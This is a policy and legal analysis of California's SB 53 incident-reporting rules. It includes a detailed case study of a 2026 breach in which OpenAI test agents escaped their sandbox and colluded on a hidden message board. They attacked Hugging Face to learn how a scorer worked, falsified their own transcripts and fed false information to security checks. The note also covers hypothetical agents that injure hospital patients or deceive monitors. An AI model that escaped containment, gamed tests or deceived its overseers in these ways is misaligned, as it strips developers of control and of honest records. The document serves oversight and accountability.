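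However, a developer may amend its report but does not have to. If it reports that one person was injured and later finds that ten were, this section does not require it to correct the figure. An agency that wanted to follow an incident as it developed would have to ask the developer for updates.

SB 53 encourages voluntary reports of critical safety incidents involving models below the computing threshold, but this provision is carelessly drafted. All four categories of critical safety incident refer to a frontier model, either directly or through the definition of catastrophic risk, so a model below the threshold cannot strictly be involved in one. The legislature presumably meant events that would have qualified if the model had been above the threshold.

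### Filing through the portal

A developer files its report through the TFAIA Portal, named for the act's initials. Cal OES provides a link and a QR code to the portal on the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's website.

The page gives filers little guidance on the difficult questions. It has a few paragraphs of background taken largely from the act's findings, a link to the full bill, and a quotation of the rule on internal-use summaries. It does not mention either incident deadline, explain what counts as discovering an incident, or list agencies to contact in an emergency, so a developer has to identify those agencies beforehand.

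Cal OES could fix much of this without new legislation by publishing a page of worked examples and asking for the date of discovery on its form, and there is a case for doing so soon. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that California's early choices, including how to triage information about incidents, will shape how it manages these risks for years. A report with four short answers may give officials little information for triage.

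### An incident discovered on 3 March

In this hypothetical case, a frontier developer uses an agent to manage its own servers. On 24 February 2026, the agent escapes its engineers' control and disrupts a hospital's computers. A patient receives the wrong dose of a drug and is injured. On 3 March, the developer learns that its agent caused the injury, which means it has discovered a critical safety incident in the loss-of-control category. At 2 p.m. on 8 March, the developer's engineers find a second copy of the agent changing the settings on drug pumps in another hospital.

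| Date | What the developer knows or does | Effect under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | The agent causes an injury, unknown to the developer | No deadline is running |
| 3 March | It learns that its agent caused the injury | The 15 days begin |
| 8 March, 2 p.m. | It finds that more patients are in immediate danger | The 24 hours begin |
| 9 March, 2 p.m. | It must have told an appropriate authority, such as the police | The 24-hour deadline expires |
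| 18 March | It must have reported to Cal OES | The 15-day deadline expires |
| 25 March | It identifies a third affected hospital | It may amend its report |

The 8th of March 2026 was a Sunday, but the act makes no exception for weekends. The developer should warn the second hospital at once, but a hospital is not the kind of authority the rule refers to. Even if the developer had already reported to Cal OES on 5 March, it would still have had to disclose the new danger to an appropriate authority by the afternoon of 9 March.

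The report due on 18 March could be brief. It would give 24 February as the date of the incident, explain that a loss of control caused bodily injury, describe the two hospital intrusions in a few sentences, and state that the incident was associated with internal use.

If the developer had known on 3 March only that its agent had disrupted the first hospital, and had learned of the injury on 8 March, it would not have discovered a critical safety incident until 8 March. The main deadline would then move to 23 March, but the 24-hour deadline would stay the same.

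### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets "another reasonable schedule" and informs Cal OES in writing. The act does not define "reasonable" or explicitly give Cal OES the power to approve or reject the schedule. The developer must also send written updates "as appropriate".

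Unlike an incident report, a summary covers what might happen and is due even if nothing has gone wrong. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the summaries by arguing that "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment". Developers' public transparency reports cover only models they release, so without the summaries the state might know nothing about a powerful model that a company was using privately to write code or run experiments.

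A summary of a developer's assessment of the risks of using a model internally could contain warnings that never appear in an incident report. If researchers set up a test to provoke deception and the model disables its monitoring, the developer does not have to report the event as an incident, because the act excludes behaviour in such evaluations. The event could still be highly relevant to assessing how dangerous the model is to use inside the company.

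How much Cal OES learns will depend on the developer, because the act requires a summary of "any assessment" but does not prescribe which tests to run or how long the summary must be. A developer cannot safely avoid the duty by assessing nothing, since its published framework must explain how it assesses and manages the risk from internal use, and it must follow that framework. But it could leave most of a thorough assessment out of the summary, and the officials reading it might not be able to tell that anything was missing.

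An earlier version of the bill would have made developers disclose these internal assessments publicly. The September amendments replaced that requirement with confidential summaries, and Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies still objected, calling the three-month interval unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might try to obtain the summaries. The security concern is reasonable, since a collection of several companies' internal risk assessments would be an attractive target. The complaint about the interval is weaker because developers may propose their own.

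A developer must report a critical safety incident separately from its regular summaries. Suppose a large frontier developer discovers on 10 April that a model doing routine internal work has deceived it in a way that qualifies as a critical safety incident, and its next summary is due on 30 June. It must report the incident by 25 April. If the discovery also changes its assessment of the risk from internal use, the June summary should reflect the change, and the developer may need to send Cal OES a written update sooner.

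## What does the state do with a report, and what will the public see?

Cal OES must review every critical safety incident report that a frontier developer files. It may share the report with other parts of government, but the public cannot obtain it through a records request. The public will get only a yearly summary that does not name companies, and the first is due on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 does not define "review" or set a deadline for it. Under section 22757.13, as CounselStack reproduces it, an official could arguably comply by reading a report once and filing it. Cal OES does not have to acknowledge the report, tell the developer what it concluded, or warn anyone else.

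Suppose a developer reports that its agent disrupted a hospital's computers and injured a patient. A useful review would establish whether the agent is still running, whether other companies' agents could do the same thing, and which officials need to know. Seven months after the act took effect, Cal OES was still working out how to review such reports. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told legislators on 10 August 2026 that the California Cybersecurity Integration Center was drawing up standard procedures so that the state would have "clear response options", according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

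### Reports from the public

Anyone can file a report confidentially through the same portal that developers use, which is on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Members of the public have no duty to report and no deadline. The act does not restrict who counts as a member of the public, so a hospital, an independent researcher or someone who lives outside California could presumably file.

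Outsiders will find the form hard to complete. It must include the same four items for every filer, including why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A hospital might know only that an automated intruder changed the settings on its drug pumps. It would probably not know whose model was responsible, let alone how much computation was used to train it.

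Cal OES may review reports from the public but does not have to. This discretion presumably spares a small staff from reviewing many complaints about chatbots, but it fits poorly with the reason for inviting such reports. In a letter reprinted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the bill's supporters cited the finding by Bommasani and colleagues that combining mandatory developer reports with voluntary user reports "maximally grows the evidence base". Outside reports add most when the developer has missed an incident or kept quiet about it, yet Cal OES may leave them unread. Unread reports will not count towards the annual summary, because it covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed.

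### Who else in government can see a report

Cal OES and the Attorney General may each pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but neither has to. The same applies to reports from employees protected by the act's whistleblower provisions.

When they share a report, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. They only have to weigh those risks, so they can still send a report that contains a trade secret to a legislator or the FBI. But the news outlet CalMatters reported in December 2025 that even lawmakers might receive copies with alleged trade secrets blacked out.

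The list of recipients does not include cities, counties, other states, foreign governments, other AI developers or the victims of an incident. In the hospital case, Cal OES could send the report to the state's Department of Public Health, but it has no express authority to send it to the county health department or to another hospital with the same pumps. The section does not forbid sending reports to recipients not on the list, though a court might read the list as complete.

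Cal OES could often avoid the problem by sharing what it learns from a report instead of the report itself. The Cybersecurity Integration Center already exchanges threat information with local, tribal, academic and private-sector partners, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing. The center could warn hospitals about a vulnerable pump without showing them the developer's report.

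Sharing reports with the federal government may matter most. Snow testified that the center was in direct contact with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security matters. They write that if a report stays inside a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets little of the benefit. They also want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies and exchange selected information with close allies, including Britain's AI Security Institute.

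The regular summaries of risk from internal use are harder to share. The power to pass on reports does not mention them, and Cal OES must limit access to "personnel with a specific need to know". That phrase might cover an official at another agency, but a cautious Cal OES lawyer could easily decide that it does not. If a summary warned that a company's unreleased model had become unusually good at hacking, federal officials might never see it. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security.

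### What Cal OES cannot do

Section 22757.13 gives Cal OES no power to investigate an incident. Officials cannot use it to inspect a developer's records, make its engineers answer questions or demand more information, or to order the developer to fix a flaw, warn victims or shut down a model. If they doubt a report, they can ask questions, but the developer can decline to answer. Cal OES might look for broader powers in the general laws that govern state agencies, but the section does not refer to any.

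In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Officials might want to ask the questions that Arnold and Llerena listed as still open soon afterwards: how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, and what it would change before restarting the tests. A developer could file a complete SB 53 report on an event like this without answering any of them. Arnold and Llerena conclude that agencies need investigative powers, because agencies often cannot know which details they need until something serious has happened.

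For now, Cal OES relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Snow told legislators that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents, even though the state considered OpenAI's below the reporting threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, said the companies' voluntary disclosures were "probably more helpful than what we're gonna get" under SB 53. She may well be right, because the law requires so little information in a report.

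Snow also described OpenAI and Anthropic as partners with a unique ability to help California respond to cyber threats. But an agency that wants these companies' tools and cannot compel them to answer may be reluctant to press them about an embarrassing incident.

Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, one that relies on companies to disclose evidence about risk and empowers government bodies to check their claims. However, Cal OES has very little power to check incident reports. In November 2026, the Governor of California released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, but that power would require new legislation.

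### Two positions and $618,000

The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES's work under SB 53, according to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). That is about 0.02% of the agency's proposed total budget. The agenda, for a March hearing, recommended leaving the item open for a later decision.

The agenda describes the SB 53 money as funding for the two reporting mechanisms, one for incidents and one for summaries of internal risk, and does not mention analysing the submissions. The budget year began on 1 July 2026, so the proposal did not cover the first six months in which developers had to report.

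Moving the reports from the Attorney General to Cal OES appears not to have saved money. The proposed budget still gave the state Department of Justice eight positions and $2.2 million, about what it had expected to need when it was going to run the reporting system itself. Cal OES's costs were additional. Legislators had not seen an estimate of those costs before they voted. According to the administration, the late amendments had kept them out of the bill's fiscal analysis.

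Two people could probably handle the paperwork. If five to eight companies each send a summary every three months, Cal OES will receive 20 to 32 a year, and the narrow definition of an incident should keep incident reports low in number. Judging what the summaries and reports mean is harder, because few people are qualified to assess both a model that deceives its monitors and one that helps make a pathogen.

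The Cybersecurity Integration Center's background in computer security seems to affect how it expects to use the material. Snow said the summaries would help it identify "risk patterns which threat actors may seek to exploit". This is a sensible use, but a summary might describe a danger from the model itself rather than from an attacker. Snow clearly understood the difference, since he told the same hearing that no human had directed the summer's intrusions.

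There are some signs that Cal OES is acquiring broader expertise. Michael Chen, who worked on *Trust but Verify* while at the University of Oxford, has since joined the agency, though the report does not give his role. On the day of the August hearing, Newsom announced an AI cyber defence programme, which Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, said would be part of the Cybersecurity Integration Center. When Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September, he told the Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, told CalMatters that the law's effectiveness would depend heavily on the agencies responsible for it and the resources they received.

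With so few staff, Cal OES needs a way to decide which reports to deal with first. Ziosi and colleagues list triage among California's early design choices. They also want the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, which triage requires. Officials would sensibly ask first whether the harm is continuing, and then whether other companies might have the same weakness. A developer does not have to address either question in its report, so an official may have to call the company before deciding how urgent the report is.

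### What a journalist can obtain

The California Public Records Act requires state agencies to release records to anyone who requests them, unless an exemption applies. SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and reports from protected employees. If a journalist asked for the report on the hospital incident, Cal OES could refuse without showing that releasing it would harm anyone. The exemption has no end date, so Cal OES could still refuse ten years later.

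Under the exemption, Cal OES does not have to release a report, but it is not expressly forbidden from doing so. The agency could publish one if no other law, such as trade secret law, prevented it. It is unlikely to do so because it has invited companies to file in confidence.

A journalist might have more success requesting records other than the reports themselves. The exemption does not clearly cover the number of reports received, the procedures for reviewing them or officials' emails about an incident, though Cal OES could try to withhold some of these on other grounds. The exemption also applies only to California's Public Records Act. If Cal OES sent a copy of a report to a federal agency, the federal Freedom of Information Act would apply to that copy, although that law also protects trade secrets and confidential business information.

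SB 53 does not prevent a developer from publishing its own report, or a hospital from describing what happened to its patients. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, noted that the details of the Hugging Face breach came from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

### The annual report

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything another law prohibits it from disclosing.

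The report goes to the Legislature and the Governor. The section does not separately require Cal OES to publish it, but the public should be able to read it, because its entry in the state's online register of required agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a space for a web link. The entry gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date and had no report on file as of August 2026.

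An incident could take more than a year to appear in the state's annual report. If a developer discovers an incident on 20 December 2026, it has until 4 January 2027 to report it. The first annual report will probably be finished by then, so the incident would not appear until the next one, in January 2028.

The only content SB 53 requires in the annual report is aggregated information about incidents, so the report need not cover causes, lessons or recommendations. It does not cover the summaries of internal risk, since they are not incident reports.

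The annual report is especially hard to write because there are so few companies. Suppose only two developers, Alder and Birch, file reports in a given year. Alder reports that its agent shut down a hospital's medication system and injured a patient. It also reports two cases in which a coding model falsified its logs to evade monitoring. Birch reports that one of its models secretly weakened a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. The annual report might state that Cal OES reviewed four incidents, one involving loss of control and three involving deception, and that one person was injured.

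A legislator reading this would not learn that two of the three deceptions involved the same model, or that the third concerned biological weapons. She could not tell whether deception was a problem at one company or across the industry. If the total rose to six the next year, she would not know whether models had become more dangerous or companies had got better at noticing incidents.

But even this bare summary might identify the companies. If newspapers had covered the hospital's troubles and named Alder, readers would know which company the loss of control involved. Birch, knowing that it had reported one deception, could work out that its competitors had reported two. A useful detail, such as the type of system that failed, would make the companies even easier to identify.

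Other agencies withhold small counts. The federal agency that runs Medicare, for example, does not publish counts of between one and ten patients. If Cal OES adopted that rule, it might have nothing to publish. NASA gives the public more information about pilots' safety reports by removing identifying details and publishing the rest. But NASA receives tens of thousands of reports a year, so it can easily conceal who filed one. Cal OES could still describe the causes of incidents in general terms, if it can do so without revealing the company.

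### Should the reports stay confidential?

Supporters of confidentiality argue that companies will be more candid if they know a report will not be made public. Candor matters more under SB 53 than under a law with stronger powers, because Cal OES cannot compel a developer to elaborate on a brief report. But Cal OES can pass a report to the Attorney General, so a company's lawyers will probably word it carefully anyway.

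Security is a stronger reason for keeping reports confidential. The Hugging Face breach began with a previously unknown software flaw, and a public report describing such a flaw before it was fixed would help criminals exploit it. That is a good argument for delaying publication, but it becomes much weaker once the flaw is fixed. Security researchers commonly give a company time to repair a flaw before they publish the details. SB 53, by contrast, exempts a report from disclosure however old it is.

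The main drawback of confidentiality is that other people cannot learn from what went wrong. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts were invaluable in analysing the Hugging Face breach, and that many of the best questions came from academics, sceptics and employees of competing AI companies. Guru told the August hearing that Anthropic had reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs because of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems, and published them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI had sent only a confidential report to Cal OES, Anthropic might not have known to check its logs.

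Developers remain free to publish, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did, because confidentiality applies to the state's copy. But OpenAI's choice was not entirely free, since Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. When a model deceives its developer inside the company, there may be no outside victim to make the incident public. Arnold and Llerena note that when disclosure is voluntary, the most open companies attract more scrutiny than those that say little.

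A time limit on confidentiality would answer most of the objections on both sides. Cal OES could keep a report confidential while the developer fixed the problem, then publish an account with trade secrets and dangerous technical details removed. The present law allows Cal OES to do something like this voluntarily, but a company would want to know the rules before deciding how much to put in its report, and only the Legislature can require publication.

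## Why did the Hugging Face breach not have to be reported?

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, as far as is known, and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it falls outside three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident. The fourth category, in which a model deceives its developer, doesn't require harm. A Cal OES official told legislators on 10 August 2026 that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold. He was probably right, given the evidence that was public at the time. But sixteen days later, investigators reported that OpenAI's agents had falsified some records of their own actions, which makes it much harder to say whether the breach met the threshold.

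### What happened

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a weekend attack by an autonomous AI system on part of the company's production infrastructure, the computers that run its public service. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events in the attack and found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It had told law enforcement but did not yet know which model was responsible.

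On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack, which it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". It had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated test environment to keep the agents off the internet. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face to find material that would help them with the test.

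OpenAI then let two outside organisations study the agents' behaviour: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

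Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete by the permitted method. They had worked out the answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that OpenAI's automated scorer would check how. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that the whole effort had not improved the agents' scores.

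The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. By the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, they had run code on 41 of its data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

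OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An internal team noticed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to ExploitGym, but on-call responders advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and resumed its tests on 7 July. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI found agents inside its own research network, and the next day it connected them to the attack on Hugging Face.

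If the breach had been a critical safety incident, 20 July would be the most natural date of discovery, and OpenAI's report to Cal OES would have been due on 4 August.

### What the investigators could examine

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning, and a copy of the message board. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but METR wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

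OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. These limits left out the first message boards in May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own network, which lasted until 19 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise extended, or how well the company had investigated and fixed it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the report was good but hardly covered OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

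Two of the questions METR did not examine matter directly to SB 53: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The answers would help determine whether the breach demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. The investigators also could not run their own tests on the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the breach.

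The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to search and summarize the transcripts. METR noticed no specific case of the model being deceptive in this analysis, but acknowledged that it could not rule it out. METR's findings on how often agents tried to deceive people are therefore less certain than its counts of messages and agents.

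### What the state decided

Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a joint hearing of two Assembly committees on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the agency later told the outlet that the act was not meant to require a report each time an AI company is involved in a cybersecurity incident.

The spokesperson's statement is true, but it does little to explain why this breach did not have to be reported. If criminals stole payroll records from OpenAI, that would be a cybersecurity incident involving an AI company, and nobody would expect a report under SB 53. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's own models carried out the attack without human direction, which is much closer to the danger the law addresses.

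Cal OES does not appear to have published any legal analysis for its view. Snow's reference to a threshold suggests that he was thinking of the injury and damage requirements, but those do not apply to deception. His testimony was not a binding ruling. The Attorney General, who enforces the act and has opened an investigation into the breach, could take a different view, and a court would then have to decide.

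### No qualifying harm

Loss of control is the category that best describes the breach in ordinary language. Hundreds of agents left the environment meant to contain them and attacked another company for days before OpenAI realized it. This was plainly a loss of control under broader definitions, such as the Assembly committee's. But to qualify under SB 53, a loss of control must also cause at least one death or bodily injury, and none has been reported.

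The breach falls outside the catastrophic-risk category only because it caused too little harm. The agents' conduct closely matches the act's list, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, and neither company has publicly estimated the cost. But even a bill of $50 million would be a twentieth of the $1 billion threshold.

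The weights category fails too, because nobody was injured and neither company has reported that anyone took a frontier model's weights.

Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach. Hugging Face's repair costs would arguably have made the loss of control reportable, and any deception of OpenAI would have been reportable even without signs of increased catastrophic risk.

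### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

Arnold and Llerena published their analysis of the deception category in July, soon after OpenAI's disclosure. They wrote that the breach may have met one or more of the category's elements, but that it was far less clear whether it met all of them.

They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, because the agents had tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information after getting around its restrictions. Another reading was that the agents had used every available means to solve the task, which would not be deceptive if they did so openly. Nothing public in July showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

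METR's report in August supplied much of this missing evidence. The transcripts were OpenAI's records of what its agents had done, and agents had deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 of them, or about 7%. At least a dozen agents helped develop ways to falsify the transcripts, and nearly a hundred tried these methods. In their written reasoning, agents openly discussed how to make a cheat look legitimate. This is much better evidence of deception than a model switching off a log for an unexplained reason.

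But every falsified entry that METR found was a small, obvious test, such as one that replaced the output of a harmless command. METR found no case of agents using falsified records on a large scale to achieve anything further. OpenAI could argue that its agents had built a tool for deception but had not yet used it against the company. That argument is reasonable for the test entries, though it would be stronger if the agents had kept the tests out of OpenAI's real records.

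Under SB 53, the model must also have deceived its own developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering with transcripts was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for breaking the rules, which is a form of monitoring, although one could argue that a scorer only marks a test and is not a control. Fooling a company's software can also deceive the company. For example, someone who submits a forged invoice to an automated payment system has deceived its owner, even if no employee reads the invoice.

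The agents were trying to defeat a check that did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test. It is debatable whether a model can act "to subvert" a control that its developer never built. The phrase describes a purpose, so an attempt should be enough, but a court might be reluctant to base a legal duty on a model's mistaken belief that a control existed.

The case is stronger for OpenAI's actual security checks, which clearly count as controls or monitoring. METR found that agents frequently reasoned about evading automated checks, including some of OpenAI's, and that this sometimes meant giving the checks false information. The agents' efforts seemed short-sighted and mostly aimed at whatever was blocking their next step, but SB 53 does not require the deception to be sophisticated.

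Agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives a representative example of the most severe cases, in which an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it misleadingly. This deceived the victim rather than the developer, so it does not count under SB 53.

Taken together, the falsified transcripts and the attempts to fool OpenAI's checks probably satisfy the deception element. In July that was only a possibility.

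### Does the exception for evaluations apply?

SB 53's exception for evaluations applies only to the deception category of critical safety incidents, and only when the evaluation is designed to elicit "this behavior". The breach began during an evaluation, and some accounts treat this as the reason it did not have to be reported. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exception by reporting that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

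Arnold and Llerena give the better reading. ExploitGym was designed to draw out hacking ability on specific tasks in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, its designers had not considered an attack on a real company. METR's description of the instructions supports their reading. OpenAI told each agent to use one specified flaw in its target and warned that other methods would fail. So the test did not invite agents to falsify their records, and its rules discouraged the cheating that agents falsified their records to hide.

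It would be hard for OpenAI to argue that the test was designed to elicit the agents' actions, because it had isolated the agents to stop them from reaching outside systems and later described their actions as unintended. OpenAI could reply that it had turned off its filters to see how far the models would go, and that evading defences is part of hacking.

An earlier incident shows what the exception does cover. In April 2026, according to KQED, a researcher testing an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model challenged it to escape from isolation and send a message back. If Mythos deceived Anthropic's monitors to do this, the exception would cover the deception, because the test was designed to elicit that kind of behaviour. But Mythos went further than asked and reached the wider internet, and the exception might not cover that.

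### Did the breach show a greater risk of catastrophe?

The deception must also occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, which they thought fell far short of the mass casualties or enormous losses the act describes.

OpenAI's later statements are strong evidence that the breach did reveal a material increase in risk, and they will make it awkward for the company to argue otherwise. In August it called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that models were reaching a level of capability that "could allow for real loss of control". It also put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also called the breach "a major warning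 shot". But OpenAI was not discussing SB 53's definition, and a warning about what future models might do is weaker evidence than a finding about the models that attacked Hugging Face.

The agents' behaviour gives mixed evidence. They recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and METR found that ethical concerns only rarely limited what they did. A handful of agents considered alerting a human, but METR found none that tried. Yet some agents refused to join the attack, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because that would have meant manipulating a real person. The agents were also pursuing a narrow goal, and their willingness to attack Hugging Face does not show that they would have attacked a power grid to get a better score. METR's agreement with OpenAI kept it from investigating whether they might have.

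OpenAI's experiments suggest that the risk depends heavily on how a model is set up. After the breach, the company measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. This is reassuring about public use, but less so about internal use, which SB 53 also covers and where those protections were missing.

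Another difficulty is that the manner of the deception must demonstrate the increased risk, whereas the most alarming part of the breach was the hacking. Read strictly, a few harmless test entries in a transcript demonstrate very little. The instruction to construe the act liberally supports a broader reading, in which the deception and the attack belong together because the agents developed both as part of the same effort to cheat.

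Three kinds of evidence could make the case for reporting much stronger:

- **A capability threshold.** OpenAI might find that the internal model had passed one of the danger thresholds in its safety framework without the company realizing it. In July OpenAI promised to review the breach under that framework.
- **Further tests.** Experiments might show that the same model would attack hospitals or utilities if doing so helped it complete a task.
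- **A delayed response.** Investigators might find that falsified records had kept OpenAI from noticing the attack or stopping it sooner.

OpenAI's account so far suggests that the attack went unnoticed because the company was not looking, rather than because the agents had hidden it. OpenAI had systems for monitoring its models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It estimated that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

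The evidence on thresholds is also inconclusive. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI's Astra model had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks. In a post the next day, OpenAI wrote more cautiously that models of this class "may" have such capabilities. In any case, Astra did not take part in the attack on Hugging Face.

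The breach probably does not meet the final element, but it comes close. A cautious developer would have reported it anyway. The report would have required only four short answers, and OpenAI had already published far more than that.

### Has the state reconsidered?

Cal OES does not appear to have publicly revisited its view. Snow testified before 26 August, when METR and OpenAI released their findings. The agency's statement to Mission Local came later, but it addressed cybersecurity incidents in general and did not mention the falsified records. In November the governor released recommendations for wider incident reporting. These would change future duties but would not decide whether the existing duty applied to this breach.

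The new evidence could also have created a new deadline. If OpenAI learned only in August that its agents had falsified their transcripts, it could argue that it had not discovered any deception before then. The latest plausible date for that discovery is 26 August, which would have made a report due by 10 September. OpenAI may have filed one without the public knowing, because SB 53 keeps reports confidential.

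### The other incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face breach was one of several incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026. On 20 July, the day before it took responsibility for the breach, OpenAI revealed that it had paused another unreleased model after it escaped an isolated environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to KQED. Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its models on 30 July. Mission Local reported that Meta's systems had also gained unauthorized access to an outside organisation, and cited a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. CBS News reported that OpenAI had revealed six more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior.

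Mission Local concluded that SB 53 "didn't cover" the Anthropic, Meta and German incidents either, but Cal OES does not seem to have made a public finding on any of them. That conclusion is probably right for the three categories that require harm, since the published accounts mention no injuries or catastrophic losses. It is harder to say whether any of the incidents involved deception. To qualify, the model must have deceived its own developer, so breaking into another company's systems is not enough.

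It is just as unclear whether OpenAI's six further incidents had to be reported. "Unexpected or concerning" behaviour could mean anything from a harmless mistake to a model lying to its monitors. For each incident, Cal OES would need to know whether the model had misled its developer, whether a test had been designed to provoke this, and what the behaviour showed about catastrophic risk. A company could disclose an incident to the press without answering any of these questions.

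The German case is the most troubling for a reporting system because the public learned of it from journalists months later. If it was not a critical safety incident, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it to the state in May or later.

### Would SB 1047 have covered the breach?

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill would have applied to the breach, citing the "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Newsom's office replied that the governor had since signed SB 53, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In July, Wiener had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law.

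The final text of SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways:

- a model acts autonomously, other than at a user's request
- someone steals, releases or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or the weights escape
- technical or administrative controls fail critically
- someone uses a model without authorization to cause or materially enable critical harm

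Critical harm included mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. A final provision covered other comparably serious threats to public safety.

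| | SB 53's deception category | SB 1047's safety incident |
|---|---|---|
| Must the model deceive its developer? | Yes | No |
| Is there an exception for evaluations? | Yes, if designed to elicit the behaviour | No |
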